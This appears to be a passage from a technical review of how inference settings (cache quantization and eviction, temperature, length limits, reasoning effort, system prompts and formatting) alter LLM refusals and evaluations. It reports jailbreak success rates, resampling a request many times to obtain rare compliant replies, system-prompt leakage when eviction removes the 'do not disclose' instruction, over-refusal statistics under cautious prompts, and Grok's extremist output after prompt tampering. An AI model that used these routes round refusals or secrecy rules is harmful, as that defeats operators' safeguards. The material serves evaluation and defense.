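4. Choose a remedy from the PCR and the number of sensitive layers.

The procedure distinguishes three failure modes.

| Failure mode | Where the refusal signal lies | Test result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier-crushes-safety | In narrow channels | PCR above 70%, few sensitive layers | One scale for every 64 channels |
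| Outlier-as-safety | In the outlier channels | PCR below 30% | Keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits |
| Multi-layer dilution | Across many layers | Many sensitive layers | Combine both remedies |

For a PCR between 30% and 70%, the procedure keeps the most sensitive layer at 16 bits and uses finer scales in the others.

The remedies can greatly reduce these losses. Using one scale per 64 channels cut Gemma 2 9B's losses at two bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. Keeping the first two of Qwen2.5 7B's 28 layers at 16 bits cut its losses at four bits from 90.3% to 1.9%. This makes Qwen's 4-bit cache about 21% larger, because each protected layer takes four times the space. Xu and colleagues give the increase as 7%, which is actually the share of layers protected. Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits, which roughly triples the size of its 3-bit cache.

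The classification is less reliable. No model had a PCR below 30%, so the pure form of outlier-as-safety remains theoretical. It is also puzzling, because wide channels already get fine enough steps and should not lose much. Qwen's PCR was 54.5% on the team's own prompts but 74.2% on AdvBench. Based on the AdvBench value, the remedy would be finer scales alone, but that remedy left 88.2% of Qwen's refusals lost. Scanning individual layers gave more consistent guidance, identifying Qwen's first layer on both sets of prompts.

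PCR also predicts the size of an improvement poorly. KIVI, a published method that gives each key channel its own scale, reduced Gemma's losses at two bits to 2.9%, but DeepSeek 7B still lost 66.4% despite a PCR of 87.5%. KIVI never increased the losses, so always predicting an improvement would have been as accurate as using PCR. Rotation is a harder test because it mixes the channels before rounding so that none stands out, which should hurt a model whose refusals depend on the outliers. At two bits, rotation eliminated Gemma's losses and raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%, as the theory predicts, but this is only one case in which losses increased.

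### Simulated and production caches

Nearly all of these results, including those for KIVI and rotation, come from simulated quantizers. The software rounds each key and value and immediately converts it back to 16 bits, which isolates the effect of rounding but saves no memory. To check the simulation, Xu and colleagues stored Qwen2.5 7B's cache in real low-precision formats on an AMD chip. The model refused all 19 harmful requests at 16 bits, 18 with 8-bit integers, 16 with FP8 and none with 4-bit integers. The real 8-bit integers changed the reply to the same request as the simulated ones.

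The team's only safety test of cache formats in a production engine used vLLM, again with Qwen2.5 7B, on 100 AdvBench requests.

| Cache format in vLLM | Requests refused | Original refusals turned into compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 99 | – |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 93 | 7 of 99 (7.1%) |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 69 | 30 of 99 (30.3%) |

With simulated 8-bit integers, the same model had lost only 0.2% of its refusals. E5M2 also uses eight bits, but only two of them store the digits, so describing a cache as "8-bit" is not precise enough for a safety report. Qwen2.5 7B was the most fragile of the eleven models in simulation, so these figures probably overstate the risk for most others.

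### Discarding tokens

Eviction shrinks the cache by deleting the keys and values of some tokens. The words remain in the chat log, but the model can no longer attend to the deleted entries. Policies differ in how they choose what to keep:

- **StreamingLLM** keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones.
- **H2O** keeps the tokens that have received the most attention from later ones.
- **SnapKV** keeps the tokens to which the last few tokens of the prompt attend most.
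- **TOVA** ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the last token alone.
- **K-Norm** deletes the tokens whose key vectors are longest, because these tend to receive little attention.

Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, count how often a request's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.10 compared with the full cache, because an average can hide such losses. They approve a setting only if a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of requests lose that much. With Llama 3.1 8B, SnapKV passed on a set of long-document tasks when it kept 75% of the cache, but failed on retrieval and tracking tasks with 32,000 tokens even when it kept 80%. A setting approved for one workload may therefore fail on another, though neither set of tasks measures refusals.

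### How eviction leaks a system prompt

Compressing a system prompt is attractive because every request reuses it. But the prompt often contains several unrelated instructions, and a compression policy may delete one of them almost entirely. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested this with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt began with a defense, which told the model not to disclose its instructions and to answer any request for them with "I can't assist with that request." A directive followed, such as a rule about the format or language of replies. The team compressed only the system prompt, then asked the model to repeat all previous instructions. They measured leakage by how much of the directive's text reappeared in the reply in the same order.

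With light compression, the models mostly kept the directive secret. At intermediate compression, leakage rose sharply under several policies, although the models still followed the directive well. They had lost the order to keep it secret but still had its text. At very high compression, leakage fell again because too little of the directive remained to repeat.

The position of the defense explains much of this. If a 100-token system prompt has a 60-token defense followed by a 40-token directive, and StreamingLLM keeps half of it, the first four tokens and the last 46 remain. These include the whole directive but only ten tokens of the defense. H2O and SnapKV also favored whichever instruction came last. When the directive came first, the models' ability to follow it deteriorated quickly instead.

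Chen and colleagues propose two repairs that leave the total compression unchanged. One is a whitelist of tokens that the policy may never delete, here the core of the defense. The other, fair eviction, keeps the same share of every instruction, which in the example means 30 tokens of the defense and 20 of the directive. The team scored each repair by averaging the gain in following the directive and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When 40% to 70% of the cache was deleted, fair eviction raised Llama 3's score by 0.22 under StreamingLLM but by less than 0.01 under H2O. Both repairs require someone to mark the relevant parts of the prompt in advance. That is feasible for a fixed system prompt but difficult for text that arrives during a conversation, which the team did not test.

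### AnchorKV

Eviction can also make jailbreaks more effective. FastKV processes every token in a model's earlier layers but passes only a selected fraction to the later ones. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports attacks on Llama 3.1 8B using adversarial prompts written by another language model. When FastKV kept a quarter of the tokens, the average success rate over ten runs rose from 29.9% to 63.2%. When Llama wrote the prompts itself, the rate rose only from 44.0% to 50.6%.

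AnchorKV changes how FastKV selects tokens. Before deployment, it averages the keys that one layer produces for harmful prompts and for similar harmless ones, and takes the difference as a "harm" direction. For each new prompt, it then scores every token:

score = a − λ · ā · h

Here a is the token's importance according to attention, ā is the average importance, and h is how far the token's key extends past a threshold in the harm direction. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and when λ is zero the method is identical to FastKV. The method keeps the tokens with the highest scores. The first four tokens and the most important 30% are exempt from the penalty.

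In a single run with λ = 10, the attack success rate fell from 68% to 13%. FastKV had already lowered the average score on long-document tasks from 49.2 to 47.6, and the penalty lowered it by a smaller amount, to 46.6. With a much stronger penalty, λ = 300, attacks succeeded 78% of the time, more than the original 68%, apparently because the method deleted too much of the prompt's content.

Ni and Lao suggest that eviction weakens refusals by deleting the harmful words that would have triggered them. But AnchorKV's penalty makes the engine more likely to delete such words, so their explanation cannot account for its success. The model may instead retain too little of the request to fulfill it. The test cannot show whether this is the reason, because it counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. It covered one model, and neither it nor the leakage experiment ran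 in a production engine.

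## Sampling settings, length limits and reasoning effort

Changing the sampling settings can turn a model's refusal into compliance without changing its logits, whereas quantization and cache compression alter the logits themselves. Operators also set the maximum length of a reply and, for a reasoning model, how much text it can write before it answers.

### Temperature and repeated requests

The temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax function turns it into a probability:

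pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A temperature T below 1 widens the gaps between logits, so the engine picks the top token more often, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Suppose a reply to a harmful request can start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance, and the refusal leads by 4 logits. The probability of compliance is then 1 / (1 + e^(4/T)). If that probability is p and someone asks n times, the chance of at least one compliant reply is

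1 − (1 − p)^n

| Temperature | Compliance in one reply | At least one compliant reply in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 99.9% |

With greedy decoding, the model would refuse all 100 times.

The example treats the first token as decisive, which is only roughly true, because a reply can still change course later.

The formula also applies to one request at a time, so an average over many requests can mislead. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each try, and each request is tried 100 times, it will comply at least once with about 63% of them. If it always complies with 1% of requests and never with the rest, the average for single replies is also 1%, but trying each request 100 times still gets compliance on only 1% of them.

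Two common cut-offs remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and finding them is the operation that failed in Anthropic's compiler fault. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the two-token example, a top-p of 0.95 eliminates compliance at temperature 1.0, because the refusal token alone has a probability of 98.2%. At 1.5 it has only 93.5%, so both tokens remain. (This assumes that the engine applies the temperature first.)

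The temperature alone does not show how random a model's replies are. Ri and colleagues list the settings that developers publish for their models. Qwen3-8B uses a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, while GPT-OSS-20B uses a temperature of 1.0 and no cut-offs.

### Measured effects on refusals

Huang and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing the generation settings alone could make open models produce harmful text. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how consistently four models refuse harmful prompts. Each model answered 876 of these prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature and no top-k or top-p cut-off. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five replies did not all get the same label.

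| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The seed has no effect on greedy decoding, so the changes at temperature zero must have another cause. Rounding probably explains many of them, since Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of the prompts. The judge also gave mixed labels to 9 of those 154 sets of identical replies, probably in part because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0.

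Many of the other changes were mild. Across each prompt's 20 replies, 24.9% of prompts received more than one label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. At least one reply complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt. For half of these, the expected number of tries to get a compliant reply was two or fewer.

Average compliance did not rise with temperature. It was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1.0, which Larsen suggests may reflect less coherent replies. Another possible reason the average did not rise is that increases on some requests can largely cancel out decreases on others. In the two-token example, a higher temperature moves both probabilities toward 50%, which raises the probability of compliance if it was below 50% and lowers it if it was above. If compliance's logit were 4 higher than refusal's, raising the temperature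 from 1.0 to 1.5 would lower the probability of compliance from 98.2% to 93.5%.

The size of the lead may also explain why some models are more sensitive than others. At temperature 1.5, a model whose refusals lead by 4 logits complies 6.5% of the time, but one whose refusals lead by 8 logits complies 0.5%. Larsen did not measure logits, but the prompts that changed most fit this explanation. It is debatable whether requests for copyrighted text are harmful, and most of the 112 in the study were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable.

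Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested repeated requests directly. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, without changing the wording, at Ollama's default temperature of 0.8. With one reply per request, none had succeeded. With 100, the share of requests that succeeded at least once depended on the judge:

- **Matching refusal phrases:** 100%
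- **A trained classifier:** 80%
- **A language model that also scored how specific and convincing the reply was:** 50%
- **Informal review by a person:** about 42%

Some of the replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent. Repeated sampling also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly marked 0.5% of refusals as harmful would have a 39% chance of finding at least one "success" among 100 refusals. The informal review makes it unlikely that such errors explain the whole result, but the true figure is uncertain.

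The experiment also used a top-p of 0.9, which would have made compliance impossible in the two-token example. The successes must therefore have come from requests where refusal had a smaller lead over compliance, or from replies that switched from refusing to complying after the first token.

### Where temperature barely matters

Temperature has less effect on some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four automated attacks on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 changed the success rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and did not change the ranking of the attacks. They conclude that evaluators need not report temperature.

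That advice goes too far because the team evaluated only ten prompts. Each prompt counted for 10 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a rise of one or two points in the chance of compliance, and a rise that small matters when someone can ask 100 times.

The judge's temperature had a larger effect. When an attack counted as successful only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered the measured success rates by 15 to 54 points. Evaluators can avoid this problem by setting the judge's temperature to 0.

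The effect also depends on the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the success rate of one attack, LAA, rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at 1.0. An attack that almost always fails has more room to gain from randomness than one that usually works. When the model was given different personas, the choice of persona mattered most at temperature 0 under LAA, but mattered more as the temperature rose under another attack, AutoDAN.

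### Replies that stop too early

Engines also limit the number of tokens in a reply. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K problems, using greedy decoding and changing only this limit.

| Maximum new tokens | Correct answers | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Eight tokens were too few for the model to work through a problem and state the result. Verma recommends raising the limit until almost no replies are cut off and the score stops improving, then reporting both the limit and the share of replies that reached it.

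Reasoning models need much higher limits because their thinking usually counts toward the limit. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode with a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all 256 on reasoning and never began its answer. It scored 8.4%, compared with 51.55% without thinking. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus ran out of tokens in 95.7% of trials on one test. Raising the limit to 24,287 tokens reduced this to 8.1%. Even then, unfinished replies had a pass rate 28 points lower than finished ones.

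A short length limit can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on how the evaluator scores unfinished replies. A harmful answer may stop before it reaches the useful details, or a model may run out of tokens before it writes its refusal. *HireWatch* (2026), a test of whether models follow US employment law, treats any reply without readable question IDs as having no violations. Under that rule, a limit that cuts replies short could make a model look more law-abiding.

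Ri and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting only the thinking, to 16,384 tokens. If a model reached that limit, they inserted the marker that ends its thinking and gave it up to 1,024 more tokens for the answer. At most 0.88% of any model's replies needed this.

### Does more reasoning make a model safer?

Many providers let users choose how much a model reasons, often with settings such as low, medium and high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared these settings for eight models on four benchmarks. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks overall but failed some they had solved at lower effort. Users usually can't see how much reasoning the model does, and a provider can change the default setting, as Anthropic did in Claude Code.

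Early evidence suggested that more reasoning makes models harder to attack. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that many attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often as the models reasoned longer, with some important exceptions. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made those models less robust when attackers could access it.

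Some later results also show a benefit from more reasoning. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B requests whose harmful purpose became clear only when the model combined several details. The table shows how often the model avoided fulfilling them.

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
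| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

With 16,000 tokens of text, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B improved from 7% at low effort to 76% at high effort. Its reasoning suggests that it improved because it recognized the purpose as harmful more often. It failed to do so in 72.7% of cases at low effort, compared with 13.0% at high effort.

Other models comply more when they reason. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is, trained on its output, and found them much less safe with reasoning on than off.

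For each of several thousand prompts, Ri and colleagues compared 32 replies written with thinking to 32 written without it. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where the outcome changed, thinking mostly made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both harmful and harmless requests. It made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of request. Forcing the models to think for longer than they normally would changed little.

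A similar risk appears in employment decisions, outside the usual tests of harmful requests. *HireWatch* included a company memo that pressured models to break the law. With the memo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B committed more violations when the evaluators turned on low-effort thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average violation rate rose from 14.5% without thinking to 17.3% at low effort and 22.8% at high effort, but the first increase was not statistically significant. In a condition with less pressure, all three models committed few violations at any effort level.

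Differences in training may account for much of the disagreement. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, ranked 32 open models by their resistance to attacks. The three safest were all reasoning models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking), and the team attributes their safety to the models' ability to reflect. But the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also reason, and they were less safe than the models they were trained from. The ranked models differ in many ways, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

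The type of request probably matters too. Reasoning can help a model notice a harmful purpose it would otherwise miss, as in Fu and colleagues' test. When the request alone determines the outcome, as it usually did in Ri and colleagues' test, further reasoning makes less difference. An evaluator can't assume that a safety result at one effort level holds at another, or that the higher level is safer.

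### The dispute over deterministic tests

Greedy decoding makes a safety test easier to repeat, and with batch-invariant kernels a server can reproduce the replies exactly. But many services use sampling, so their users can receive replies that the test never produced.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that making inference deterministic is the wrong goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and a greedy test shows only one of them. Rare jailbreaks and policy violations may appear only after many samples and changes of wording. Determinism also helps attackers in one respect, because a prompt that works once will work every time. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability:

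- **Bitwise determinism:** every run gives exactly the same output.
- **Distributional reproducibility:** individual replies vary, but each outcome occurs about equally often from one set of runs to the next.
- **Semantic stability:** the wording varies, but the meaning or the result stays the same.

They would make the second and third the main goals, but they accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, checking whether an update broke something, and some audits.

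The main counterargument is that a test can be deterministic without greedy decoding. To sample a token, an engine draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the two-token example at temperature 1.0, a number below 0.982 might select refusal and a higher one compliance. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so an evaluator can generate 100 replies with seeds 1 to 100, which may include rare ones, and reproduce them all later.

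Fixing the random seed reproduces a reply exactly only if the logits are also the same each time. Suppose rounding moves the boundary between two tokens from 0.9820 to 0.9821. The token then changes only if the random number falls between those values, which happens on average once in 10,000 draws. If every token in a 5,000-token reply carried that risk, about 39% of replies would change. Batch-invariant kernels remove this source of variation, so they make tests with sampling more reproducible too. Users of hosted models have less control. OpenAI offers a seed setting and an identifier for the system behind each reply, but it promises only mostly consistent results, as Joshi and colleagues note.

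Fixing the random seed makes sampled replies reproducible, but judging a model by one reply per request can still understate or overstate how often it complies. For example, if the first token determined whether the model complied, then under greedy decoding the model would always refuse a request with a 40% chance of compliance and always comply with one with a 60% chance. Greedy tests therefore miss rare harmful replies to requests that the model usually refuses, but they can also overstate average compliance.

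An evaluator needs only a few samples to learn what a model usually does, but far more to find rare failures. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, Larsen found that a single reply had the same label as the majority of five replies for 90.3% of prompts, and that the majority of three replies did for 94.8%. After 100 refusals in a row, however, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model complies with that request at most about 3% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 refusals in a row. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping greedy decoding as a control and also reporting how the chance of at least one harmful reply grows with the number of attempts.

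## System prompts, chat templates and conversation history

The text around a user's request, unlike sampling settings, affects the logits the model computes, so adding one sentence can change a reply as much as asking a different question would.

### How an instruction reaches the model

A system prompt enters the model as tokens in the same sequence as the user's message, so it can influence every token of the reply. Training teaches a model to follow text between the system markers, but nothing in the computation limits an instruction to the tasks its author had in mind. If a bank adds "Keep answers under 50 words" because its assistant gives long answers about fees, the instruction also affects the reply to a customer who needs six steps to report a fraud.

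Instructions can also interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that models follow instructions less reliably as more are added to a prompt, mainly because particular pairs conflict. A single rewrite of the prompt recovered 11 percentage points for the weakest model and changed little for strong ones.

The content of a prompt seems to matter more than its length. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 22.9 on a test of tool use with the default prompt, 23.6 when that prompt appeared twice, and 37.5 with new instructions that made the prompt about as long as the doubled version. Scores on this test can vary by up to 3% between runs, so only the gain from the new instructions is clearly real.

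An operator can change the text around a request in four main ways, apart from the documents it retrieves:

| What the operator edits | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Adding a limit on the length of replies |
| Chat template | Omitting the marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Tool descriptions | Adding a sentence that recommends one tool |
| Rules for keeping earlier turns | Replacing old messages with a summary |

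### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, but not the API that developers use to access the models directly.

| In effect | Change | Models |
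|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 10 | Loss of earlier reasoning in some sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 16 to April 20 | Length limits in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In its tests, the lower setting slightly reduced intelligence and greatly shortened delays on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. It added notices and an effort selector, yet most users kept the default. Anthropic then reversed the change and set the default to "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for its other models.

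The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made earlier edits. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and chose tools oddly. The affected requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

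This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and the company's daily use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One experiment, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but the developer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 open and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

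The third change was meant to address Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length. A new line in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not name that evaluation, and it says the line lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes, so the figure does not estimate how much worse Claude Code became overall.

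The changes began on different dates and affected different users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It also promised to:

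- apply model-specific instructions only to the model they target
- introduce changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, after a trial period
- have more employees use the exact public version of the product
- give its code-review tool access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when it had that code

These controls would probably catch another harmful line in a prompt, but they are less certain to catch another fault in old sessions because none of them specifically adds tests of sessions that have been idle.

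Further evidence suggests that asking for brevity can reduce accuracy. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based on misinformation, with a system prompt that was either neutral or asked for short answers. Asking for short answers significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of the models, by up to 20%. A short answer may leave no room to explain why a question's premise is false. The effect was small on more general questions in *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), where a request to write as concisely as possible lowered average correctness by 1.7 points.

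### How system prompts change refusals

If a new system prompt raises a model's refusal rate, the model may have become better at recognizing unsafe requests, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects by testing 13 models with 72 system prompts. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

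d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

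The prompts mostly changed c, the threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.553 with prompts that emphasized answering and 0.302 with prompts that emphasized refusing, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. At a typical d′ (the ability to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones) of 2.4, a model would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the refusal prompts, compared with 74% and 4% with the answering prompts. More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse, without significantly changing d′.

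The evidence is strongest for the ten open-weight models, which received 850 requests, while the three frontier models received only 28 to 30. The automated labels matched a human rater's on only 72 of 105 replies.

The effect on refusals can be much larger for a single model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked five models 36 questions about protein design, some harmless and some about dangerous organisms or toxins. It asked each question five times with each system prompt. The table shows the share of replies that were refusals.

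| Model | No system prompt | Helpful research assistant | Researcher who uses judgment | User described as a credentialed researcher | Told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
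| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

One cautious instruction moved Nova Pro from refusing none of the questions to refusing most of them. DeepSeek R1 refused 0% of the questions with a "helpful research assistant" system prompt and 15% with no system prompt, but different panels of judges labeled the two sets of responses, which may explain part of the gap.

The Claude models' stability is weak evidence about how Claude itself responds to system prompts, because most of their refusals arrived as a notice that Anthropic's API had filtered the content. Weidener and colleagues conclude that a filter in front of the model probably made the decision. Sonnet 4.6 did refuse more of the harmless questions when the prompt vouched for the user, 61.7% instead of 41.7%. The confidence intervals for these figures overlap slightly, although the paper describes them as separate.

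Changing a system prompt can alter a model's behavior in ways that an ordinary accuracy test doesn't detect. *OffTopicEval* (2025) varied the length of system prompts that restrict a chatbot to one job. Longer prompts raised one Qwen3 model's refusal rate for disguised off-topic requests from 2.5% to 23.5%. Accuracy on the permitted job barely changed across the models tested.

### Two Grok incidents

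xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. In a statement that 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes, xAI dates an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI did not name.

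For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that it did so even in response to unrelated questions. In 404 Media's example, the exchange began when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. Space Daily reported that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the topic. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one matched xAI's statement.

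xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll that May too, but xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible.

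The second incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, when xAI updated code that runs before the model receives a post. According to xAI, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update restored old instructions for interpreting users' posts, and these made Grok susceptible to the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. On July 8 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

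NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed a directive from the prompt that day. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces xAI's apology, in which the company says it removed the old code and restructured the system to prevent further abuse, and promises to publish the new prompt.

xAI described the cause as independent of the language model. The weights had not changed, but they still determined how Grok responded to the instructions. Musk wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's behavior through the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model, as Maginative (2025) reported. Another model might have reacted differently to the same text. xAI published no test that would separate the two influences.

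### Formatting that should not matter

Formatting can change scores even when the instructions stay the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews early results by Sclar and colleagues, who varied details of the prompt's format. Llama 2 13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was only 6.4. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

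Some later models were still sensitive to formatting. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, put worked examples before each question and changed only the character separating the examples. Across 30 characters, the scores of three open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, varied by 18 to 29 points. An evaluator could put any of the models first by choosing the character. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69.3%, so most characters lowered its score much less than "?" did. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points.

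Some of these differences come from how the scoring program reads the answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on the same questions in five formats. The gap between the best and worst format averaged 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-72B. When the prompt demanded plain JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually began with a code-block marker. The program could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies in that format and scored the rest as wrong. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which probably lowered scores for the format that asked for reasoning before the answer.

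Results are mixed on whether larger models are more robust. Qwen2.5-72B was the largest model in Mehta's test and the most stable. Su and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was about as sensitive as the 8B version, and more sensitive on one test. Their comparison is better evidence about the effect of size because both models come from the same family.

These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, and *EvalSafetyGap* treats them as a reason to check whether safety scores have the same problem, not as proof that they do. The main fault in Mehta's test would not carry over directly, because a judge can recognize a refusal even when it does not follow a required format.

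### Template errors on other companies' servers

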